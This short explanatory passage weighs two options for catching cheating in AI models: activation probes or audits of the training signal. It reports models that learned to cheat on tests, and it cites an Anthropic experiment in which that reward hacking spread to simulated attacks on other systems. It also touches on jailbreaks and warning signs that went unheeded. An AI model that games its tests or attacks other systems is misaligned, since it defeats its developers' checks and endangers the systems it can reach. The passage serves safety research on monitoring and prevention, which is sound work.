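One argument for funding activation monitoring first is that auditing the training signal would not prevent some failures, such as new jailbreaks. Anthropic's experience also shows that developers can add training environments faster than they can check them. A probe may catch cheating even if nobody knows which environment taught the model to cheat, and it protects users while developers look for the cause.

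The main objection to spending on probes is that the examples needed to fit one could often help a developer find the cause of the failure instead, which would prevent the same failure in later models. An alarm is also useless if nobody acts on it, as happened with some of OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

The best argument for audits is that one repair to the training signal protects every copy of the model trained afterwards and costs nothing per request. The repair may also prevent wider misbehaviour that a probe trained to detect cheating on tests might miss, such as the simulated attacks on other systems in Anthropic's experiment.

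One objection to auditing the training signal first is that the wider harm from faulty tests is uncertain, since Golechha and colleagues did not find it consistently in open models. Most faults in tests may also matter little, since much stricter tests barely improved Zhang's small coding models. A developer could spend months correcting tests that would have done no harm, while the model already in use remains just as vulnerable to jailbreaks.
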